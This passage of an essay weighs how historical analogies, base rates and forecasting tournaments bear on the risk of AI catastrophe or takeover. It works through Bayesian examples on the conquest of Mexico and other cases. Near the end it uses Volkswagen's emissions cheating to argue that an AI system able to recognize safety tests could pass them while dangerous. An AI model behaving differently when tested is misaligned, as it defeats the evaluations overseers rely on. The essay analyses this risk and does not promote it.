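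The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. It is hard to decide when a narrow class has become too small. Suppose that 10 of 100 past technologies caused a disaster, including one of the five that closely resemble AI. Narrowing the class to those five seems to double the base rate from 10 to 20 percent. But if the five were no more dangerous than the rest, there would still be about a 41 percent chance of at least one disaster among them, so the higher rate is hardly evidence that technologies like AI are more dangerous. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed choosing the class with standard statistical methods that accept an extra distinction only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Those methods need far more cases than anyone has for technologies that might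 end the world.

A forecaster can sometimes split the question into steps and use a different reference class for each. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on whether companies build a very capable system, whether governments restrict it, whether its developers can control it, and how much damage it could do if they can't. Records of computing, past bans and industrial accidents are each evidence about one of these steps. Controlling a system more intelligent than its makers has the weakest precedents, and most of the disagreement is about this step. Splitting the question at least keeps a good base rate for one step from making the estimates for the others look more precise than they are.

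Some choices between reference classes also don't need settling, because either class would lead to the same decision. For a world of 8 billion people, Freitas-Groff's lower average of 0.03 percent corresponds to 2.4 million expected deaths, and his higher average of 4 percent to 320 million. Even the lower figure would justify inexpensive safety tests, if they worked. The choice of class matters much more for an expensive measure such as a worldwide pause, which could seem excessive at the lower figure but overdue at the higher one.

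## Do historical comparisons make forecasts more accurate?

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested since the 1990s whether comparisons with past cases improve forecasts, and have found that they usually do. The tests mostly used questions that were resolved within months. Historical comparisons have a worse record on AI. People who had forecast other subjects very well expected far too little progress in AI, and some of them were skeptical because of the field's history.

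### Plans and deadlines

The best-known argument for the outside view is a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published in 1993. Kahneman had joined a small team that was designing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. According to *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), the team members predicted that their proposal to the education ministry would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the one colleague with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was probably worse than average, and the project ended up taking eight years.

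The experienced member already knew all this when the team made its predictions and only needed a prompt to use it. This makes the story a persuasive example for the outside view. But it is a single case, and people retell it because the outside view turned out to be more accurate.

In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 123 people to estimate when they would finish a computer assignment. Most estimates were too optimistic. People who first thought about similar assignments were less optimistic, especially if they explained how those assignments related to the new one. Those who gave this explanation were twice as likely to finish by their predicted time as people who hadn't thought about past assignments. Later predictions are easier to meet, so this result is better evidence that recalling past work reduces optimism than that it makes estimates precise.

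### Predicting how disputes end

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real disputes and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. In one, nurses were threatening to strike over pay. In another, two countries had moved troops to their border in a quarrel over a dam. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes matched how it had ended. The researchers then used the outcome of the top-rated conflict as the forecast, regardless of what the expert expected.

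| Method | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| With only one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| With two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| With two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

When Green and Armstrong published the study in 2007, they reported the same main results. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight disputes.

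The comparison has two weaknesses that the table doesn't show. The researchers didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted experts who had looked for analogies and found none as using unaided judgment. In two of the disputes, those experts supplied all of the unaided forecasts, so the comparison there is between experts who knew of similar cases and experts who didn't. Excluding those two disputes, the scores are about 44 percent with analogies and 34 percent without, a gap of ten points instead of fourteen. The 60 percent at the bottom of the table comes from only 23 forecasts, so the true figure could easily be anywhere between 40 and 80 percent.

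Experts who thought of more analogies made more accurate forecasts, perhaps mainly because the closest of several analogies is likely to be a better match than the first to come to mind. Counting analogies doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies and chose the outcome that most of them supported, accuracy fell from 46 to 40 percent. With so few disputes, that difference could be luck, but the study provides no evidence that counting cases works better than using a single close match.

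Stopping at the first analogy can lead to serious mistakes. American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after considering only one comparison, the Welsh port of Milford Haven. That port had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

Experts also made 22 forecasts that contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Only a quarter of those forecasts were right, while the researchers' rule would have been right in 45 percent of the same cases.

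But historical comparisons aren't always the best way to predict how a dispute will end. Green also had students act out the parties' roles in eight conflicts, and their outcomes matched the real ones 62 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for forecasts from structured analogies. Role-playing uses the details of the case, which forecasters taking the outside view are supposed to set aside.

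### Training people to use comparison classes

Much larger tests came from the forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. Each year volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions and gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. One competing team gave some of its volunteers, chosen at random, a training course that took less than an hour. Among other things, the course taught them to start from a comparison class (another name for a reference class) and its base rate. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues analyzed all four years of results.

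The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says 80 percent scores 0.08 if the event happens (0.2² + 0.2²) and 1.28 if it doesn't (0.8² + 0.8²). Someone who always says 50 percent always scores 0.5. Training improved the average score by 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year. In the first year, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

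In the final year, trained volunteers ticked boxes to show which of ten recommended habits they had used for each forecast. Comparison classes had the strongest link with accuracy, although volunteers ticked that box for only 580 of about 6,700 explanations. This part of the study wasn't an experiment, so the link may exist because better forecasters like comparison classes more. Reviewing one's past forecasts was also linked with worse accuracy in the same data, and Chang and colleagues reasonably suggested that people tend to review their forecasts after getting something wrong.

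The first year is a better test, because some volunteers took a different course. It taught them to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases instead of looking for base rates. Their scores improved by 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for the volunteers who learned about comparison classes. So the experiment shows that an hour of training makes people better forecasters, but not that learning about comparison classes was the reason.

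### From missile tests to extinction

Historical comparison suits all these tasks much better than it suits forecasting AI. Students had finished assignments before, nurses had gone on strike, and Russia had tested missiles. The tournament volunteers also learned within months whether they had been right, so they could find out which comparisons worked and drop the others.

Nobody can learn about human extinction that way. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider ordinary tournaments a poor fit for such questions because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. This is a concession from Tetlock, who helped lead the team that ran the training experiment and had good reason to think well of tournaments.

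### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger and Tetlock then helped run a tournament on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how it brought together 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Nobody will know for decades whether the forecasts for 2100 were right, so the organizers rewarded long-range forecasts partly by how well each person predicted what the others would say.

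The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. The organizers' definition of extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

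The teams started their pandemic forecasts from historical base rates. Most began with a 0.3 to 0.35 percent chance per year of a pandemic that would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. If that rate continued, the chance of such a pandemic by 2100 would be roughly 20 to 24 percent. Teams that counted different centuries got annual rates as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 0.5 percent, which imply about an 8 or 32 percent chance by 2100. The teams then argued about how much modern medicine and biotechnology had changed the odds, but they were at least all adjusting a historical base rate.

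They had no such number for AI, and the two sides cited different history. Skeptics pointed out that past predictions of human-level AI had been wrong, and that disasters that kill even a tenth of humanity are extremely rare. More worried forecasters pointed to decades of growth in computing power and to how much AI systems had recently improved. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterward that many of his colleagues suspected another round of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He disagreed, but he understood why someone who followed AI through the headlines would see 75 years of exaggeration.

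The gap between the groups is an imperfect measure of the difference between forecasting skill and expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Some participants also complained that the organizers had been too generous in deciding who counted as a superforecaster, and that many of their teammates barely joined the discussion.

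### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI systems later achieved.

| What AI was tested on | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
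| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse on every line. On climate technology, both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, though both groups guessed far too high. Across all the questions, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. The superforecasters may have done better on hydrogen and worse on AI because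 they were generally suspicious of promising technologies.

Later forecasts of AI had the same problem. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

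AI researchers were more accurate than superforecasters or the public, but they made some very large mistakes. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were the only group Todd found too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that things they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

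Todd was partly grading his own work, but he gave much of it low marks, which makes his account more credible. A bigger problem with his scorecard and the tournament's is that the misses aren't independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat their forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, so many of the misses may come from a single error about the pace of progress. Forecasters also did well on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had much.

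### Extending the line

Trend extrapolation is another way to forecast from history. The forecaster takes one measured quantity and assumes it will keep changing as it has so far, instead of counting similar cases. The models of long-run economic growth are elaborate versions of this.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. The typical superforecaster or expert beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur.

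Extrapolating trends has also worked well for predicting AI's own skill at forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. In August 2026, he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute now thought AI had probably drawn level with skilled humans in its tests. But people remember successful extrapolations more than failed ones, such as the prediction that world population would become infinite in November 2026.

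Choosing a trend involves some of the same judgment as choosing a reference class. Todd says that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, which proved too slow. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months. Those two results can be extended to different forecasts for two years later. The score will reach 12 percent if it keeps gaining two points every six months, or 64 percent if it keeps doubling.

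### What the misses say about catastrophe

The evidence doesn't quite show that the outside view failed on AI, because the tournament's scores don't separate forecasts that used base rates from forecasts that didn't. If superforecasters were counting earlier waves of AI hype, they may have counted the wrong thing. Failed predictions of human-level AI are a natural class for judging the next such prediction, but they are a poor guide to next year's test scores. Someone who took the outside view by checking how soon AI systems had mastered earlier tests would probably have expected faster progress.

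The misses are even weaker evidence about which side is right about extinction. None of the 38 questions was about whether people could keep control of a highly capable system, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to draw a trend from. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run dangers were all close to zero.

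Faster AI progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, by their own account. After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could do any work that humans can. The superforecasters who answered raised their median chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. The experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent, still six times the superforecasters' figure. Since both groups were assuming very capable AI, most of their disagreement must be about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

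## When should a historical case change a forecast?

Base rates and trends are little help in judging whether people could control a highly capable AI system, so writers on the subject often rely on single cases, such as the Spanish conquests. A case should change a forecast when it was more likely to happen if the forecaster's claim is true than if the claim is false. It should count for less if people would have told the story whether or not the claim was true, and for nothing if the ways it resembles AI did not affect how it ended.

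Most of the practical advice on using past cases was written for governments deciding whether to go to war. Philosophers have separately studied when an analogy is sound and how historians infer events from documents.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on the uses of history for public officials, and published its methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) summarizes them. Officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. When someone raises a past case, they write down how it resembles the present situation and how it differs, and May thought they should keep talking until they had at least three points of each kind. They also say what odds they would accept on the outcome they expect, and ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May called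 that last question "Alexander's Question", after a doctor who asked it in 1976, when the US government was about to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Such lists can show when someone has drawn a broader lesson than the case supports. In 1950 President Harry Truman compared North Korea's invasion of the South with the aggression of Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1930s. The New York Review of Books, in its review of *Thinking in Time*, explains that this comparison supported driving out the invaders, which the League of Nations had failed to do, but gave Truman no reason to conquer North Korea. When he tried, China entered the war and pushed the Americans back.

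But an official can also fill in the lists of likenesses and differences to suit a conclusion. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memo that compared France's war in Vietnam with America's and found many differences and almost no likenesses. France had been fighting a major, unpopular war with half a million troops, whereas Johnson had just won an election and had committed few soldiers. Bundy was comparing the end of the French war with the start of the American one, and France in 1950 would have looked much more like the United States in 1965.

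Counting similarities and differences doesn't settle whether a historical case is comparable enough to change a forecast. The foreign policy think tank FPRI (2016) observes that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities, so a strict count would reject nearly every comparison.

The evidence for the method is a set of case studies. The main success among them is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies unusually carefully. They dropped weak ones, such as the Berlin blockade, and a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to launch a surprise air attack. Donato concedes that it would be simplistic to credit history with resolving the crisis. Neustadt and May knew how each of their cases had ended, so we can't use the book to estimate how often careful use of history ends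 badly.

*Analogies at War* (Khong 1992) studies Johnson's 1965 decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to work out what is at stake, which options might succeed and which would be wrong, as well as to justify what they have already decided. But they tend to pick cases that look similar on the surface. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, suspects that this habit also led the Obama administration to compare Afghanistan with Vietnam. Leaders also hold on to an analogy as the evidence against it mounts. A writer on AI who has relied on a case for years will probably underreact when historians revise it, which is a good reason to answer Alexander's Question (what new evidence would change the writer's mind?) before the revision arrives.

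### Which similarities matter

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but Reid had no reason to think that having a moon produces life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Mary Hesse tried to rule out such arguments with three conditions. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the outcome in the known case, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that cause.

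Hesse's condition, that the shared properties be causally linked to the predicted one, is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its noise. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction. But Franklin treated his list as a reason to do an experiment, and nobody can safely test a prediction of AI takeover that way.

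Paul Bartha's more recent tests allow for cases like Franklin's. They require a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the outcome, such as a causal link, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. They also require that no known difference would break this connection in the new case.

Until historians agree on why the Spaniards beat the Aztecs, nobody can say which differences between Cortés and an AI would invalidate the analogy. If the Spaniards won mainly because the Aztecs' enemies joined them, the critical question is whether an AI could recruit human allies, and its lack of horses doesn't matter. If steel weapons and ships decided the war, the critical question is whether an AI would have a comparable technical lead.

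A difference between a historical case and the situation being forecast can strengthen an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but the argument for life then is stronger because cold makes life harder. Similarly, an AI that could copy itself would differ from Cortés, who needed reinforcements, but this difference would make its task easier.

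The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each depends on particular facts. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just beyond the edge of the sunlight, and inferred that they were mountaintops. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. If Norton is right, Bartha's tests are still useful questions, but only someone who knows a lot about both the history and AI can answer them.

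If an analogy passes Bartha's tests, people have a reason to take its conclusion seriously and investigate it, but the tests don't measure how probable the conclusion is.

### A worked update

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can supply a number. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

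new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that small groups with modest advantages can often take over much larger societies. She then learns of a conquest that looks like an example. She thinks such a conquest had a 60 percent chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. (The numbers are invented.) If she is certain that the conquest happened, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Multiplying her old odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, by 3 gives new odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43 percent.

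In practice, she has only read a story about the conquest. Suppose people would tell the story 90 percent of the time if the conquest happened and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. If the claim is true, the chance that she hears the story is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

If the claim is false, the chance is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The likelihood ratio falls to 2.23, and her estimate rises only to 36 percent. If people would tell the story half the time even if it were false, because its moral is so good, the ratio is 1.28 and her estimate is 24 percent.

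| What the forecaster learns | Chance of learning it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conquest certainly happened | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| A story that people would tell 10% of the time if it were false | 58% | 26% | 2.23 | 36% |
| A story that people would tell 50% of the time if it were false | 74% | 58% | 1.28 | 24% |
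| The conquest certainly didn't happen | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

The drop from 36 to 24 percent comes entirely from the story's appeal. For example, Easter Island's population crash is an appealing warning about waste, and people kept repeating it for decades on thin evidence.

The starting figure of 20 percent must not already account for the story. Most people who worry about AI takeover have known about Cortés since school, so another essay about him should change their forecasts only if it contains something new.

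The claim in this example is also about societies in general, and a forecast about AI usually changes much less than the probability of the general claim. If the forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent when small groups can often take over large societies, and at 5 percent when they can't, then raising the probability of the general claim from 20 to 43 percent raises her forecast of a takeover from 6 percent to about 7.

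### When historians overturn a case

Suppose the forecaster has moved from 20 to 36 percent because of the story, and historians then show that the conquest never happened. She should first remove the earlier update, which takes her back to 20 percent. She should then update on the absence of a conquest, which is evidence against the claim here because the chance of no conquest was 40 percent if the claim is true and 80 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so her estimate falls to 11 percent.

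If she forgets the first step and applies the ratio of 0.5 to her current 36 percent, she gets 22 percent. That leaves her slightly more confident than before she heard the story, even though everything she has actually learned counts against the claim.

The absence matters in this example because the claim made the conquest quite likely. Many cases in arguments about AI were unlikely even if the claim they support is true. Someone who believes that states can give up powerful weapons would never have predicted that Japan in particular would give up guns. Suppose Japan had a 5 percent chance of doing so if the belief is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. If Japan did give up guns, the likelihood ratio is 5, and a 20 percent estimate that the belief is true rises to 56 percent. If Japan didn't, the ratio is 0.95/0.99, and the estimate falls only to 19 percent. Learning that such a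 surprising story is false should therefore return people roughly to their original estimate, and it gives their opponents little evidence against the belief.

Historians are rarely certain, though. If there is still a 20 percent chance that the conquest happened, the forecaster can take a weighted average of her two possible estimates:

0.2 × 43% + 0.8 × 11% ≈ 17%.

Historians can also revise their account of what caused an event without disputing that it happened. Suppose they conclude that an epidemic was the main cause of the conquest. The conquest would then have been likely even if small groups can't normally take over large societies. If its probability on that assumption rises from 20 to 50 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the estimate falls from 43 to 23 percent. This is why the dispute over smallpox's role in Mexico matters to Kokotajlo's argument even though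 nobody doubts that Tenochtitlan fell.

### Retellings that share a source

Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, argues that historians reason in roughly this way, whether or not they know the mathematics. When several documents agree, historians ask how likely the agreement would be if the documents had a common origin, and how likely it would be if they had separate origins.

His example is a restaurant's phone number. Two people who ate there both say they can't remember it, but each agrees to guess seven digits, and they give the same number. Neither is reliable alone, but two random guesses would match only about once in ten million tries. The number is therefore probably right, as long as the two didn't confer and weren't both thinking of their hotel's number. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. Seven people would all have to say yes before the chance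 of getting that result from random guesses fell below 1 percent.

This works only if the witnesses are independent. A writer who copies an earlier one adds no information and may add mistakes. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies the same reasoning to spying, multiplies the reliability of each link in a chain. If a source who is 90 percent reliable passes on a report that is 50 percent reliable, the result is 45 percent reliable. The story of an Ottoman ban on printing seems to go back to one French traveler, so the many books that repeat it count as a single weak report.

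A forecaster who counts retellings of one case separately can greatly overestimate a risk. If she reads the conquest story in three books and multiplies her odds by 2.23 each time, her estimate rises from 20 percent to over 73 percent. If all three books copied the same chronicle, her estimate should rise only to 36 percent. Even three independent chronicles would raise it only to just under 43 percent, because at most they would make her certain that the conquest happened. Similarly, when Kokotajlo and Miller both cite Cortés, their citations count as one case.

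Witnesses who have never met can also agree because they want the same thing. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, members of the Iraqi opposition told Western intelligence services that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They wanted him overthrown, so they would probably have said this whether or not it was true. Spanish conquistadors who asked their king for rewards shared a reason to exaggerate what a few Spaniards had done without help. Testimony is better evidence when it goes against the witness's own interests.

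Vivid detail can mislead too. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" described mobile weapons laboratories in such detail that German and American officials believed him. Details are strong evidence when separate witnesses agree on them, because they would be hard to match by chance. Adding details to one person's uncorroborated account makes it less likely to be entirely true, since each of them could be false.

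### A checklist

Most of this advice fits into five questions that a reader can ask about any historical case in an argument about AI.

1. What job does the case do: existence proof, frequency, mechanism or policy lesson?
2. What do specialists think now, and how many independent sources do they have?
3. Which cases are missing, especially ones that ended differently?
4. Which shared feature carries the inference, and does it affect the outcome?
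5. What revision would change your mind?

The answer to the second question can change quickly. *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* describes historical beliefs as constantly under revision, so that every historian who does research is in a sense a revisionist. Agreement among specialists is stronger evidence in some fields than in others. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in a review of Tucker's earlier book *Our Knowledge of the Past*, reports his view that a consensus is a good sign of knowledge when it is uncoerced and unites a large, varied group. Thin evidence may rule out many accounts of an event and still leave several plausible. A forecaster should then work through each of them instead of choosing the most convenient.

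Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests does well on the checklist, and the Ottoman ban on printing does badly.

| Question | Volkswagen's emissions tests | The Ottoman ban on printing |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Mechanism: passing a test means little if the subject can recognize it | Frequency: one of many failed attempts to contain a technology |
| Specialists' view | Researchers measured the emissions on the road, and the company confessed | There was probably no ban, and the story rests on one unreliable source |
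| Missing cases | Honest carmakers, who matter only for how common cheating is | Technologies that governments suppressed early |
| Shared feature | The subject can tell when it is being tested and gains by passing | A ruler wants to stop a useful invention |
| Revision that would matter | Evidence that a faulty part, not software, caused the difference | Discovery of a decree that banned printing |

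The evidence that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests is unusually good. In 2014 American researchers drove the company's diesel cars with measuring equipment on board and found emissions far above the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015 and pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017, which was against its interest. The case is still an imperfect comparison for AI, because engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, whereas an AI system would have to learn to behave differently when tested.

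Even this strong case should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether AI systems will be dangerous. Volkswagen would have cheated whether or not they are, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1. But the case should make it less reassuring when an AI system passes a safety test. Suppose a safe system passes 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one only 20 percent. Passing is then good evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of almost 5. If the dangerous system can recognize the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the ratio is barely above 1.

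The Ottoman case fails on the second question, and finding a new decree wouldn't change that, because a ban that held for more than two centuries hardly counts as a failure.

### The charge of false precision

Critics of this approach can fairly say that nobody knows whether the chance of a conquest was 60 percent or 35 percent. Multiplying such guesses produces a figure like 36 percent, which is still a guess even though it looks like a measurement.

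*From Unreliable Sources* answers that exact values don't matter when the gap between two explanations is wide enough, just as it makes no difference whether two strangers would guess the same phone number once in ten million times or once in five million. Tucker likewise accepts that historians don't calculate probabilities, and thinks a large difference in likelihood is enough for them. This answers the critics fairly well on whether an event happened, but helps much less with what the event implies about AI, where the gaps are narrow. Suppose the forecaster's 60 percent could be anything from 40 to 80, and her 20 percent anything from 10 to 30. Even if she is certain that the conquest happened, her estimate could then be anywhere from 25 to 67 percent, and she would be wrong to report 43 percent without giving that range.

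But rough numbers can still support a firm conclusion when a case is weak. If people would tell the story half the time even if it were false, the same wide ranges give an estimate between 21 and 28 percent. The likelihood ratio is highest if the conquest was certain to happen when the claim is true and impossible when it is false. Even then it is only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which gives an estimate of 31 percent. The forecaster can therefore be confident that the story should change her estimate only a little, although she has no idea how likely the conquest was.

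Describing the strength of evidence in words still involves guesswork. Intelligence services have long graded sources from A to E for reliability and their information from 1 to 5 for credibility. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, analysts disagree about what a phrase such as "usually reliable" means, and most sources reportedly end up with the same safe grade, B2. Two people who call the conquest of Mexico "fairly strong evidence" may also have very different likelihood ratios in mind, perhaps 1.3 and 8. If they wrote the numbers down, they would see that they disagree and could then argue about the estimate behind the difference, such as how much smallpox contributed to the conquest.
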